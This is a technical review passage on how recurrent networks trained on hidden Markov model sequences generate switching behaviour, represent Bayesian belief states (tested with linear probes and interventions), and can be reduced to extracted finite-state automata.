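Torre and colleagues also ran their networks with noise variances of 0.1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. They report that the orbit kept its shape and that its radius grew linearly with the variance. Their printed equations imply a different relationship. The network obeys

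$$h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh_{t-1}+Ux_t),\qquad y_t=Ah_t,$$

with no bias terms. Now multiply every noise vector by a positive number $c$, and write $h'_t$ for the new hidden states. Both runs start from zero, as in training, so $h'_0=c\,h_0$. If $h'_{t-1}=c\,h_{t-1}$ at some step, then

$$h'_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(W c\,h_{t-1}+U c\,x_t)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh_{t-1}+Ux_t)=c\,h_t.$$

The relationship therefore holds at every step. (For a run that starts elsewhere, the starting state must also be multiplied by $c$.) The whole trajectory is a scaled copy of the original, so the orbit keeps its shape. Its radius is proportional to $c$, the factor by which the standard deviation of the noise changes, so quadrupling the variance should double the radius.

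The logits also grow by the factor $c$, so the largest one remains the largest. The dominant logit changes at exactly the same steps at every noise level. Only the symbol probabilities change, because softmax turns larger differences between logits into more extreme odds. If a symbol is favoured by 99 to 1 at a variance of 1, the equations give the following values:

| Noise variance | Relative radius from the equations | Relative radius if proportional to variance | Odds of the favoured symbol |
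|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 4.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 660 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 3 | 2,900 to 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 9,800 to 1 |

Weak noise would thus produce more stray symbols without more switches between slow regions. Someone who counted every change of symbol might wrongly conclude that the network switches faster when the noise is weaker. A generator also works best near the noise level used in training, because its odds match those of the HMM only near that level.

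At $c=0$ the network rests at its fixed point of zero, so all three logits are zero and the network emits each symbol with probability one third.

The reported growth may look linear because a square-root curve is fairly straight over this range. A straight line fitted to the second column of the table accounts for 95% of its variation, and Torre and colleagues show density contours without a fitted curve. The program could also be multiplying the noise by the listed values instead of their square roots, which would make the radius proportional to those values. Torre and colleagues' second-order noise term can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because it is proportional to the variance by construction.

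The code might also contain bias terms that the paper omits. The machine-learning library PyTorch includes them in its standard recurrent layer unless the user turns them off. The derivation holds for the printed equations, whose only trained parameters are $W$, $U$ and $A$. With a constant bias $b$, multiplying the noise by $c$ would affect timing in the same way as dividing the bias by $c$, so noise strength could influence the switching rate.

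Running the network twice from zero, with all the noise doubled the second time, and comparing the hidden states would show which version applies. If the network has no biases, the second set should be exactly twice the first, even on a computer, because doubling a binary number introduces no rounding error. As another check, its resting state without noise should be exactly zero in every unit.

### How much of the resonance account survives

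In self-induced stochastic resonance, the strength of the noise helps determine the period of the rhythm. Torre and colleagues claim this of their generators, writing that the period depends on how noise variance and slow integration interact. But in the printed equations, changing the noise strength uniformly does not change the period.

This is because the barriers in such a network scale with the noise. Before a switch, the input to a kick neuron fluctuates around a level below zero. Both the distance of that level from zero and the size of the fluctuations come from activity that the noise sustains. When the noise doubles, both double, and the neuron crosses its threshold at the same steps as before. In the standard theory, the barrier stays the same while the noise grows, so escapes become more frequent.

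This also removes one of the best tests for distinguishing noise-driven escape from self-induced stochastic resonance. In a ReLU network without biases or other constant input, the switching rate does not change with noise strength under either mechanism. The regularity of the switching also cannot show the peak at an intermediate noise level that is typical of resonance.

A researcher could learn more by varying the noise that reaches one population, leaving the rest unchanged, and measuring the switching rate in each direction. Torre and colleagues varied $\mu$ between 0 and 2, but they report only eigenvalue counts for the intermediate values. Adding the same small constant input at every noise level would also help by giving the thresholds a fixed scale, but the result would then describe a slightly different network from the one they trained.

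Resonance could still reasonably describe how a single switch develops. Noise may build up slowly in the large populations until the kick neurons release it quickly, and the chance of a switch may rise during each dwell. That would make the dwell times more regular than the HMM's, but a network that matched its target well would have very little of this regularity. The experiments support a role for the kick neurons and their noise drive in switching, but they do not establish resonance. The printed equations rule out the idea that overall noise strength sets the period.

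## Belief states in networks that predict the next symbol

A next-symbol predictor reads symbols that an HMM has already produced and has to infer from them whether a switch has happened. Unlike a noise-driven generator, it doesn't have to start switches itself, and it has no injected noise that a researcher could silence or rescale.

This takes almost no work in the running example, because a 1 or a 3 identifies the latent state with certainty. A noisier HMM shows the difficulty better. Suppose it again stays in its latent state with probability 0.95 at each step, but the first latent state emits 1 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2, and the second does the reverse. A 3 in a run of 1s could then be a stray symbol or the first sign of a switch, and only later symbols can help tell which.

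### How each symbol changes the belief

The belief state, the ideal observer's probabilities for the latent states, changes with each symbol. The observer first allows for a possible switch, then applies Bayes' theorem to the new symbol $x_t$:

$$b_t(j)=\frac{E_{jx_t}\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}}{\sum_k E_{kx_t}\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ik}}.$$

With two latent states, one number is enough, the probability $b$ of the first. Suppose the observer starts at 0.5 and reads a 1:

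$$b=\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.5}=0.8.$$

The HMM may switch before the next symbol, which lowers the probability to $0.95\times0.8+0.05\times0.2=0.77$. A second 1 then raises it to

$$b=\frac{0.8\times0.77}{0.8\times0.77+0.2\times0.23}\approx0.93.$$

The belief never exceeds 0.983, however many 1s follow, because a switch is always possible. If 3s then arrive, the belief falls to 0.78 after the first, 0.43 after the second and 0.16 after the third. The ideal observer treats a single 3 as probably stray, and two in a row as slightly more likely than not to mean a switch.

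Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that prediction is more complicated than generation, because even an observer who knows the HMM exactly has to work out which latent state it is in. This HMM has only two latent states, but the observer's belief about which one it is in can take infinitely many values, each with a different best prediction.

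The same rule applies when a program feeds the predictor's own draws back as input, although there is then no latent state to infer. After a long run of 1s, an ideal predictor assigns a probability of 0.24 to a 3. If several 3s happen to come up in a row, they lower the belief enough to make further 3s likely, and a switch has occurred.

### One map for each symbol

Fixed-point analysis usually holds the input at zero, but a predictor with one-hot inputs never receives a zero vector. A better approach is to hold each symbol constant in turn. If $e_x$ is the one-hot vector for symbol $x$, the network has a separate map for each symbol,

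$$F_x(h)=f(Wh+Ue_x),$$

with its own fixed points and its own Jacobian at each of them.

In the belief update, the map for 1 has a stable fixed point at 0.983, and the map for 3 has one at 0.017. The belief would approach the corresponding fixed point if either symbol repeated endlessly. Each map has a slope of 0.25 at its fixed point, so late in a run of 1s, any earlier difference in belief shrinks about fourfold with each symbol.

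This slope gives a numerical test for a trained network. A smooth change of coordinates doesn't change the eigenvalues at a fixed point. If the network carries out the same update in smoothly transformed coordinates, its Jacobian at the fixed point for repeated 1s should therefore have an eigenvalue of about 0.25, even if the belief is spread over many units.

In use, the symbols keep changing, so the state is drawn towards one fixed point and then another. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, describe the belief update as an iterated function system. Each step applies one of several maps to the current belief to get the next one, and the map is chosen at random with probabilities that depend on the current belief. If the maps bring different beliefs closer together, the process settles onto a fixed set of beliefs, which is usually infinite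 even when the HMM has few latent states.

The HMM determines whether that set has gaps. In the example, the map for 1 sends the interval [0.017, 0.983] to [0.219, 0.983], and the map for 3 sends it to [0.017, 0.781]. These images overlap and together cover the original interval, so the possible beliefs leave no gaps. If the staying probability falls to 0.75, the images become [0.629, 0.904] and [0.096, 0.371], and no sequence of symbols can produce a belief between 0.371 and 0.629. Applying the maps again for each further symbol creates smaller copies of this gap within both images, and repeating this indefinitely produces a fractal.

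A fractal cloud of hidden states is weak evidence that a network tracks beliefs, because an untrained RNN with small random weights also applies one contracting map per symbol and can produce a fractal. The researcher has to show that each sequence of symbols leads to the point in the cloud that corresponds to the correct belief.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests this correspondence. The researcher runs the trained network on many sequences, records its activity $a$ after each one, and calculates the correct belief $b$ from the known HMM. Least squares then finds the matrix $L$ and the constant vector $c$ that make

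$$b\approx La+c$$

as accurate as possible. A linear probe can rotate, stretch and flatten the activity but can't bend it. If the fit is good on sequences that played no part in finding $L$ and $c$, the network's activity contains a flat image of the beliefs.

Shai and colleagues first found such images in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They used Mess3, an HMM with three latent states and three symbols, whose beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. Each layer of their transformer passed on a vector of 64 numbers, called the residual stream, and a plane in this 64-dimensional space contained a close copy of the fractal. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the probe to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced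 the fractal from arbitrary activity.

Finding the beliefs for Mess3 inside a network may show little more than that the network predicts the next symbol well, because the beliefs can be calculated from its predictions. The same is true in the two-state example, where the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is $0.23+0.54b$, which can be solved for the belief $b$. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that repeats two random bits followed by their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones.

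Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The transformer therefore kept information that it would need only for later predictions. The probe recovered the full pattern only when it read all the layers together, because the last layer had lost some of the distinctions.

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that the vector from which a next-symbol predictor computes its output need not be a belief state. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols, but an RNN can't, so its complete hidden state has to contain everything it will use from them. If an RNN predicts perfectly, its hidden state must therefore determine the probabilities of all future sequences. Those probabilities could still be a very complicated function of the hidden state, but a linear probe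 can show that the function is simple.

Simplex, Shai's research group, explains why the result was surprising in transformers. Belief updating is naturally recurrent, whereas attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier positions, handles all positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the group found a distorted version of the belief geometry after the first attention layer, which matched what attention alone could compute. An RNN doesn't face this obstacle because its update already has the form that Bayes' theorem requires.

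### Belief geometry in recurrent networks

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) extended the test to RNNs in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, and credit Keenan Pepper with an earlier confirmation. They trained a transformer, a vanilla tanh RNN and two gated RNNs (an LSTM and a GRU), which have extra units that control what the network keeps. Each network had four layers with 64 units or dimensions per layer and learned to predict sequences of eight symbols. The probe read the 256 numbers from all four layers together.

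They chose four processes. One was a version of Mess3 in which each latent state lasts ten steps on average and emits its own symbol 85% of the time. No HMM with finitely many latent states can generate the other three, but mathematical models with three or four dimensions can. Two of these models describe small quantum systems, and the third goes beyond quantum theory. The networks were ordinary programs that read ordinary symbols. For these three processes, the "belief" is a vector that determines the probability of every future sequence, but its entries are not the probabilities of latent states.

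The table gives the root-mean-square error of the probe for the vanilla RNN:

| Process | Smallest kind of model that generates it | Error after training | Error with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | HMM with three latent states | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| Bloch Walk | One quantum bit | 0.002 | 0.056 |
| FRDN | One three-level quantum system | 0.002 | 0.054 |
| Moon | Three-dimensional model beyond quantum theory | 0.001 | 0.097 |

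The errors for the trained LSTM, GRU and transformer were 0.005 or less on every process. For the LSTM and the transformer, Riechers and colleagues also compared the angles between decoded beliefs with the true angles on three of the processes and found an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. All four designs therefore learned nearly the same geometry.

The untrained networks did better than the contrast in the table suggests. In Mess3, the beliefs have a root-mean-square distance of at least 0.63 from their average, so a probe with an error of 0.036 explained more than 99% of their variance using the activations of a network with random weights. Such a network retains traces of the last few symbols, and the probe can combine its 256 activations into an approximate belief. Training made the error 18 times smaller, but a high $R^2$ alone would not have revealed this improvement.

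FRDN is the only one of the four processes for which Riechers and colleagues say the next-symbol probabilities don't determine the belief, so it provides the best evidence that the RNNs kept more information than they needed to predict the next symbol. But it is an easy case. It has two symbols, a and b, and every a resets the belief completely, so the network only has to count the b's since the last a. Overfitting is also a greater risk than in Mess3, because the probe has 257 parameters for each dimension of the belief and FRDN has at most 510 sequences of up to eight symbols, compared with 9,840 for Mess3. However, a probe of the same size did much worse on the untrained network.

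The study trained only one network for each combination of design and process, 16 in all. Its eight-symbol sequences are shorter than the average dwell time in Mess3, so the results provide little evidence about whether a network can maintain an accurate belief over hundreds of symbols.

A good fit doesn't identify the HMM that produced the data, and neither does a match in output statistics. Riechers and colleagues compared the networks with the smallest model of each process, whose belief geometry is unique up to a linear transformation.

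The dimension of a joint belief grows quickly when several independent processes run at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined three copies of Mess3 with two of the Bloch Walk. A joint belief about all five processes has 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only ten in total. The transformer's activity came to occupy about ten dimensions, with a separate subspace for each process. It is still an open question whether RNNs represent beliefs in the same way.

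### Can a linear network track beliefs?

A linear RNN omits the activation function $f$ from its recurrent update. If such a network could track beliefs, it would be much easier to explain, because a linear approximation would be exact everywhere. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* suggests that this is possible. Its linear networks, which have a softmax readout, predict near-optimally with either hand-set or trained weights. The trained networks also contain low-dimensional representations of the latent-state probabilities, although they were never given those probabilities during training.

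This is surprising because the belief update is nonlinear. The reason is easiest to see in log-odds, $\ell=\ln\frac{b}{1-b}$. In the two-state example the exact update is

$$\ell_t=\ln\frac{0.95\,e^{\ell_{t-1}}+0.05}{0.05\,e^{\ell_{t-1}}+0.95}\;\pm\;\ln 4,$$

with a plus sign for a 1 and a minus sign for a 3. The evidence from the new symbol is simply added. Only the first term, which allows for a possible switch, is nonlinear. It never exceeds 2.94, however strong the earlier evidence was, so a few contrary symbols are always enough to reverse the belief.

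A linear filter has to replace this term with $\alpha\ell_{t-1}$ for some constant $\alpha$. Linearising the exact update at a belief of 0.5 gives $\alpha=0.9$, which works badly. After a long run of 1s, such a filter needs seven 3s to bring the belief below one half, while the ideal observer needs two. With $\alpha=0.7$ and 1.21 in place of $\ln4$, the match is much closer:

| Symbols read | Ideal observer | Linear filter |
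|---|---|---|
| One 1, starting from 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Two 1s, starting from 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| A long run of 1s | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Then one 3 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Then a second 3 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Then a third 3 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The linear filter discounts old evidence at a fixed rate instead of limiting how much that evidence can count. For this HMM, the two methods give similar beliefs on these sequences.

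In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) prove that a linear network can reproduce the ideal belief exactly if the latent states follow one another in a fixed cycle. For each latent state, the network stores the logarithm of the state's unnormalised probability. At each step it moves these values round the cycle and adds to each the logarithm of the new symbol's probability in that state. A softmax then turns the values into the belief.

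For latent states that follow a fixed pattern except for rare departures, Zhao and colleagues use a discounted version,

$$w_t=(1-\delta)\,P\,w_{t-1}+\delta\log e(x_t),$$

where $w$ contains the scores, $P$ moves them according to the usual pattern and $e(x_t)$ contains the probability of the new symbol in each latent state. If departures have probability $\varepsilon$, a suitable choice of $\delta$ keeps the long-run chance of picking the wrong latent state to the order of $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The ideal observer's error shrinks at the same rate. The discount $\delta$ has to shrink with $\varepsilon$, but more slowly than $\varepsilon$ does, because a filter that hardly forgets can't respond to a departure.

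They checked this on an HMM with two latent states that usually alternate and each emit their own symbol 90% of the time. They ran 20,000 simulations for each of 23 values of $\varepsilon$, from 1/30 to 1/250. The error fell towards zero with suitable discounts, but not with discounts that were too small. The theorem also covers an HMM that stays in each latent state for a long time, in which case the pattern maps each state to itself.

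Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) reach a much less favourable conclusion about linear RNNs in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*. They consider a program whose variables change at random and whose print statements sometimes reveal part of the result. Each such statement rules out some latent states, so the ideal observer sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Rescaling requires division, which is nonlinear, so a linear network has to leave it to the readout and store unnormalised probabilities that keep shrinking.

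In their example, the observer considers states 2 and 3 equally likely. A random step moves half of the probability into state 1, then a print statement rules out state 1. The correct belief is again one half for each of states 2 and 3. The linear network instead stores a quarter for each, and these numbers halve with every further round. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round them to zero after about 150 rounds.

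Noisy symbols cause the same problem if the network stores raw probabilities. In the two-state example, each symbol multiplies the stored total by that symbol's probability, which is at most 0.761, so the total would become too small for 32-bit arithmetic within 400 symbols. Programs for HMMs have long avoided this by rescaling at every step or working with logarithms. Siems and colleagues note that both methods make the exact update nonlinear.

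The positive and negative results are compatible because they make different assumptions:

| | Exact filter of Zhao and colleagues | Discounted filter of Zhao and colleagues | Argument of Siems and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of latent state | Fixed pattern | Fixed pattern with rare departures | Frequent random mixing |
| Symbols | Noisy evidence | Noisy evidence that never rules out a recurring state | Reveals that rule out some states |
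| Stored quantity | Log scores | Discounted log scores | Unnormalised probabilities |
| Goal | The exact belief | The most probable latent state | The full belief, on any sequence, at finite precision |

Picking the right latent state and predicting the next symbol are different goals. A filter can pick the right state most of the time and still be badly overconfident, which would harm a next-symbol predictor because its loss depends on the probabilities. The trained linear networks' near-optimal predictions are therefore useful additional evidence.

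Siems and colleagues analyse two natural ways for a linear network to store the belief and conclude that stable tracking "appears infeasible" without nonlinear rescaling or restrictions on the reveals. They do not prove that every linear network must fail, and their training experiments concern deterministic changes, which linear networks tracked well. However, if a symbol reveals the latent state completely, the network can discard its old state and start afresh, so frequent full reveals prevent the decay.

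Torre and colleagues use HMMs of both kinds. In their two-state chain, every 1 or 3 fully reveals the latent state, so a linear predictor should work well. Their ring of four latent states is closer to the unfavourable case. Each state emits only two of the three symbols and shares them with other states, so a symbol can rule out some latent states without identifying the current one. Comparing linear and nonlinear predictors on long sequences from the ring would test this directly.

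Zhao and colleagues' experiments show that rescaling affects how well agents learn. They trained agents to move around a ring of 12 positions using only noisy signals from four beacons. An agent that received the exact log scores learned slowly and unreliably because the scores became increasingly negative. The same scores, converted to probabilities with a softmax, gave the best results of all the memories they tested.

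### Does the network use the belief?

A successful probe shows that the activity contains a belief, but the network may compute its output from something else. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) give good reason to treat the belief's presence and its use as separate questions. They trained GRUs to estimate future reward in two tasks modelled on experiments with mice, in which a smell predicted a drink after a variable delay. Estimating reward requires a single number, while the belief in these tasks has 25 components.

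A linear probe explained 38% of the variance of the beliefs in one task and 41% in the other before training, and 61% and 67% after training. Network size strongly affected how closely the activity resembled beliefs, but had no comparable effect on how well the networks estimated reward. A network could therefore do its task well even if a linear probe could not accurately recover the belief from its activity.

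In two further tests, Hennig and colleagues decoded the true latent state from the network's activity and compared the network's dynamics with those of the belief. Some untrained networks supported accurate estimates of reward and partly resembled beliefs, but only the trained networks had dynamics similar to the belief's. Comparing the fixed points and eigenvalues of each symbol's map would extend the test of dynamics to networks that predict the next symbol.

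Even matching dynamics are only indirect evidence that a network uses its belief states. Li and colleagues tested use directly by changing the hidden state of their maze-solving networks. A network that started a maze from scratch typically took about 250 steps to settle into a solution. Starting it with the hidden state from a solved run reduced this to about 50. Randomising the dimensions of that state that correlated most strongly with the task removed the advantage, and the remaining dimensions were irrelevant.

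Riechers and colleagues' evidence that their networks use the beliefs is that, in the LSTM and the transformer, the probe's error fell along with the prediction loss during training. This is suggestive, but they did not alter the beliefs, and some other change in the weights could have both improved prediction and made the beliefs clearer.

For a predictor trained on the two-state example, Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate the exact effect an intervention should have. After the network reads a single 1, its belief is 0.8 and it gives another 1 a probability of 0.66. If a researcher then changes the hidden state so that the probe reads 0.2, the probability of another 1 should drop to 0.34. If the next symbol is a 1, the belief should become 0.54 instead of the 0.93 it would reach without the intervention, and later predictions should follow from that value. If only the first prediction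 changed, that would show that the researcher had altered the output but not the network's memory.

Many hidden states give the same reading on a probe, and some may never occur in normal use, so it would be safer to copy the new hidden state from another sequence that leads to the desired belief. As a control, one can swap the hidden states of two sequences that have different symbols but nearly equal beliefs. This should leave all later predictions almost unchanged. If the predictions change substantially, the network is using information about the past that the belief leaves out.

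## Replacing the network with a finite-state machine

A next-symbol predictor that tracks beliefs can pass through infinitely many hidden states. If a table with a few rows predicted the next symbol almost as well, it would be far easier to read than the network's weights. Researchers have extracted such tables from RNNs since about 1990. The methods suit predictors much better than noise-driven generators, which don't read symbols.

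### Deterministic and weighted automata

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) has finitely many states, each with fixed probabilities for the next symbol. The current state and the symbol that follows determine the next state, so someone who knows the starting state can always work out the current state from the output. In an HMM, they usually have to guess the latent state, because the symbols don't determine how it changes.

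A weighted finite automaton (WFA) has a starting vector $\alpha$, a matrix $A_x$ for each symbol $x$ and a final vector $\beta$. It gives a sequence the weight

$$f(x_1\dots x_n)=\alpha^{\top}A_{x_1}A_{x_2}\cdots A_{x_n}\beta.$$

Every HMM is a WFA with $A_x[i,j]=T_{ij}E_{jx}$, where $\alpha$ holds the starting probabilities and $\beta$ is all ones. The vector that the automaton carries from symbol to symbol is then the belief state before rescaling. In general, though, a WFA's weights need not be probabilities and can be negative. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states in which the sequence "ba" has weight 21 and the states hold the values 50, −14 and 7. Even after rescaling, these values cannot be read as the probabilities of being in each state.

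### Two latent states, infinitely many deterministic ones

A deterministic machine must keep two histories apart if any continuation has different probabilities after them. This can require infinitely many states even for the two-state running example. A 1 reveals the latent state, but each 2 that follows leaves the observer a little less certain. After a 1 and then $n$ 2s, the probability of another 1 is $0.495\,(1+0.9^{\,n+1})$:

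| Symbols read | Probability of 1 next | Probability of 3 next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.941 | 0.050 |
| 1, 2 | 0.896 | 0.094 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0.856 | 0.134 |
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | 0.820 | 0.170 |

Each value of $n$ gives a different prediction, so no finite PDFA is exact, but one can come very close. A machine that tracks only whether the last symbol other than 2 was a 1 or a 3 has a loss less than 0.0002 nats per symbol above the minimum of about 0.25.

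The noisier two-state HMM, whose states emit their usual symbol 80% of the time, is harder to approximate. The possible beliefs about its current state form a range without gaps, and the probability of a 1 varies over an interval 0.52 wide. A PDFA whose predicted probabilities are never off by more than $t$ therefore needs at least $0.52/(2t)$ states, which is three for $t=0.1$, 27 for $t=0.01$ and 261 for $t=0.001$. The number of states in an extracted PDFA can depend more on the chosen precision than on the number of latent states. A WFA needs only two states for either HMM, but its states are harder to interpret.

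### Counting moves between clusters

The older family of methods groups the network's hidden states. In *Extracting stochastic machines from recurrent neural networks trained on complex symbolic sequences*, Tino and Vojtek (1997) trained an RNN on one long, unpredictable sequence. They built stochastic machines by dividing the network's state space into regions and estimating the probabilities of moving between them. They then compared the machines with the network using entropy spectra, which measure the variety of symbol blocks with varying emphasis on common and rare ones.

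Measures of this kind can reveal learning that doesn't show up in the usual error. In *Extracting finite-state representations from recurrent neural networks trained on chaotic symbolic sequences*, Tino and Koteles (1999) report that training left the mean squared error almost unchanged even though the networks had learned a great deal about the sequence.

A typical version of the method has four steps:

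1. Run the trained network on a long sequence and record its hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group the hidden states with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres and assigns each point to the nearest.
3. For each symbol, count how often reading it moves the network from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$.
4. Divide each count by the total for its row to get a transition probability.

Network states in the same cluster may move to different clusters after the same symbol, so the result is usually a weighted finite automaton (WFA). The randomness in these transitions comes from the clustering, because the network's own update is deterministic once the symbol is known.

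For a PDFA whose states and transitions are already fixed, counting also gives the best next-symbol probabilities. *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata* (Suresh, Roark and colleagues, 2021) proves that each state should use the average prediction over the histories that lead to it, weighted by how common those histories are. This minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from using the machine's probabilities in place of the network's.

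Natural language makes the counts very sparse. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied an LSTM that sorts news titles by topic. The data contained 20,317 different words, about half of which appeared no more than twice. With 40 clusters, most rows of most matrices had no counts. When the team filled the empty rows with zeros, the automaton agreed with the LSTM on 26% of titles. Using counts from similar clusters raised agreement to 80%, and further adjustments raised it to 84%. For an LSTM that detects toxic comments, the final agreement was 94%.

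These percentages measure one decision per text, so they are little evidence of whether the method can reproduce random sequences. Wei and colleagues also clustered the network's outputs instead of its hidden states. This merges histories that have the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones, as in Shai and colleagues' exclusive-or process. Sparse counts would be less of a problem with only three symbols.

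### Querying the network as a black box

*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) avoids clustering the hidden states. It adapts L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning automata by asking questions about them. The adapted method builds a table with a row for each prefix (a sequence already read) and a column for each suffix (a possible continuation). Each entry is the network's probability for the last symbol of the suffix, given everything before it. Probabilities of whole sequences would not work, because they become so small that all long sequences would look alike.

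1. The table starts with the empty prefix as its only row and the single symbols as its columns.
2. The algorithm extends each prefix by each symbol. If the new row differs from every existing row by more than a tolerance $t$ in some column, the algorithm adds it to the table.
3. Two rows may agree within $t$ although their continuations do not. In one example from the paper, the empty prefix and "aa" give the same next-symbol probabilities, but after one more "a" the probability of yet another "a" is 0.7 in one case and 0.5 in the other. The algorithm adds the column "aa", which separates the rows.
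4. It groups the rows into states. All members of a state must agree within $t$, and each symbol must lead from a state to only one other.
5. It samples sequences from the network and from the machine, up to 500 of each in the experiments, and compares their predictions after every prefix. A difference greater than $t$ is a counterexample. The algorithm then adds that sequence and all its prefixes to the table and returns to step 2. If it finds none, it accepts the machine.

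Suppose a network predicts the running HMM perfectly and the tolerance is 0.1. The empty prefix, 1 and 3 differ widely, so each gets a row. The prefix 12 differs from 1 by only 0.045, so it does not get one, and the machine has three states. The shortest counterexamples contain three 2s in a row, and the chance of finding one in a thousand sequences of 100 symbols is only about one in ten. With a tolerance of 0.02, the same network produces a machine with 19 states, because 12 becomes a separate state and so do longer runs of 2s, up to eight after a 1 and eight after a 3.

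Agreement within a tolerance is also not transitive. At $t=0.1$, the prefix 122 agrees with both 1 and 1222, but 1 and 1222 differ by 0.12. If all three are in the table, the algorithm has to put a boundary somewhere between them, and the data do not determine where.

Weiss and colleagues add thresholds for rare symbols because a softmax network never gives an impossible symbol a probability of exactly zero, and following such symbols would fill the table with useless states. They usually ignored new prefixes whose last symbol had a probability below 0.01. In the running example, a 2 has a probability of exactly 0.01, so a tiny error in the trained network could determine whether the algorithm considers the prefix 12.

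The resulting machine is guaranteed to be within the tolerance on every prefix in its table, even if the researcher stops the algorithm early. For other prefixes, the guarantee is only probabilistic, because the algorithm tests a sample of sequences.

### Spectral extraction and the 2019 results

Another black-box method starts from a Hankel matrix, a table in which each entry is the probability of a prefix followed by a suffix. If a WFA with $k$ states generates the process, the rank of this matrix is at most $k$. A singular value decomposition therefore gives both a suitable number of states and the automaton's matrices. *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach* (Eyraud and Ayache, 2021) applies this method to any RNN trained to predict sequences.

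Weiss and colleagues compared the two black-box approaches and n-grams on two-layer LSTMs. An n-gram is a table that predicts each symbol from the previous few. The word error rate is the share of positions at which the machine and the network disagree about the most likely next symbol. SPiCe was a sequence-prediction competition.

| Training data | States from queries | Error, queries | Error, spectral | Error, n-gram |
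|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-state cycle | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.129 |
| Parity of 0s and 1s | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.189 |
| SPiCe 1, tolerance 0.1 | 1 | 0.376 | 0.319 | 0.337 |
| SPiCe 1, tolerance 0.05 | 152 | 0.093 | 0.319 | 0.337 |
| SPiCe 2 | 962 | 0.080 | 0.263 | 0.278 |
| SPiCe 4 | 4,999 | 0.301 | 0.453 | 0.099 |
| SPiCe 14 | 4,999 | 0.442 | 0.531 | 0.079 |

When a small PDFA had generated the training data, the queries recovered its exact structure, usually in about a minute. They also did well on most of the small synthetic languages in SPiCe, but n-grams were clearly better on the natural-language, software and biological data. In SPiCe 1, halving the tolerance and removing the thresholds for rare symbols increased the number of states in the machine from 1 to 152.

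The word error rate is a poor measure for random outputs. A machine that repeated the last symbol with probability 0.6 instead of 0.94 would make the same top choices as the network and score perfectly, but it would switch far too often. Weiss and colleagues avoided measures based on probabilities because spectral automata do not always produce valid probabilities. A PDFA does, so comparing its loss with the network's would be more informative.

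Later work has improved the search and changed where the states come from. Okudono and colleagues use hidden states to decide which sequences to test first as counterexamples. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) merges states that behave alike and recovers faithful automata for all the Tomita languages, a standard set of simple test languages. *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) uses networks with as few nonlinear units as possible. The linear regions of such a network serve as the symbols, which removes the need for a separate clustering step, and the resulting code provably preserves important topological properties of the dynamics. The two-parameter forecasting rule that Hemmer and colleagues published in 2026 continues this line of work.

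### Can clustering invent states?

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen (1994) argued that a finite machine extracted from a continuous network may be an illusion, mainly because the network may be chaotic. For example, suppose the rule $x\to4x(1-x)$ is applied repeatedly, and each step is recorded as A if $x$ is below 0.5 and B otherwise. The letters look like flips of a fair coin, so an extracted machine would choose between them at random, although the rule is deterministic. Kolen also ran a network of three units from 1,000 starting states within 0.01 of a single point. After 50 steps, the states had spread over the whole region that the network visits. However finely a researcher divides the state space of a chaotic network, states that begin in the same cell will eventually separate.

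He also showed that how complex the machine appears can depend on the observer. He considered points that rotate at different constant speeds and recorded which part of the circle each point was in. With the circle divided into two parts, the recorded sequences formed a context-free language, which is already too complex for a finite automaton. With three parts, the same motion produced a context-sensitive language, which is more complex still.

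Clusters can be just as misleading when the dynamics aren't chaotic. For example, a single linear unit might keep 98.8% of its activity at each step and receive Gaussian noise. The distribution of its activity has one central peak, and there are no slow regions. K-means with two clusters would still divide the activity at zero, and the activity would cross zero on about 5% of steps, the same rate at which the two-state HMM switches. If the clusters were the states of a Markov chain, the activity at two steps 20 apart would have opposite signs 44% of the time, but the figure is only 21% for the linear unit.

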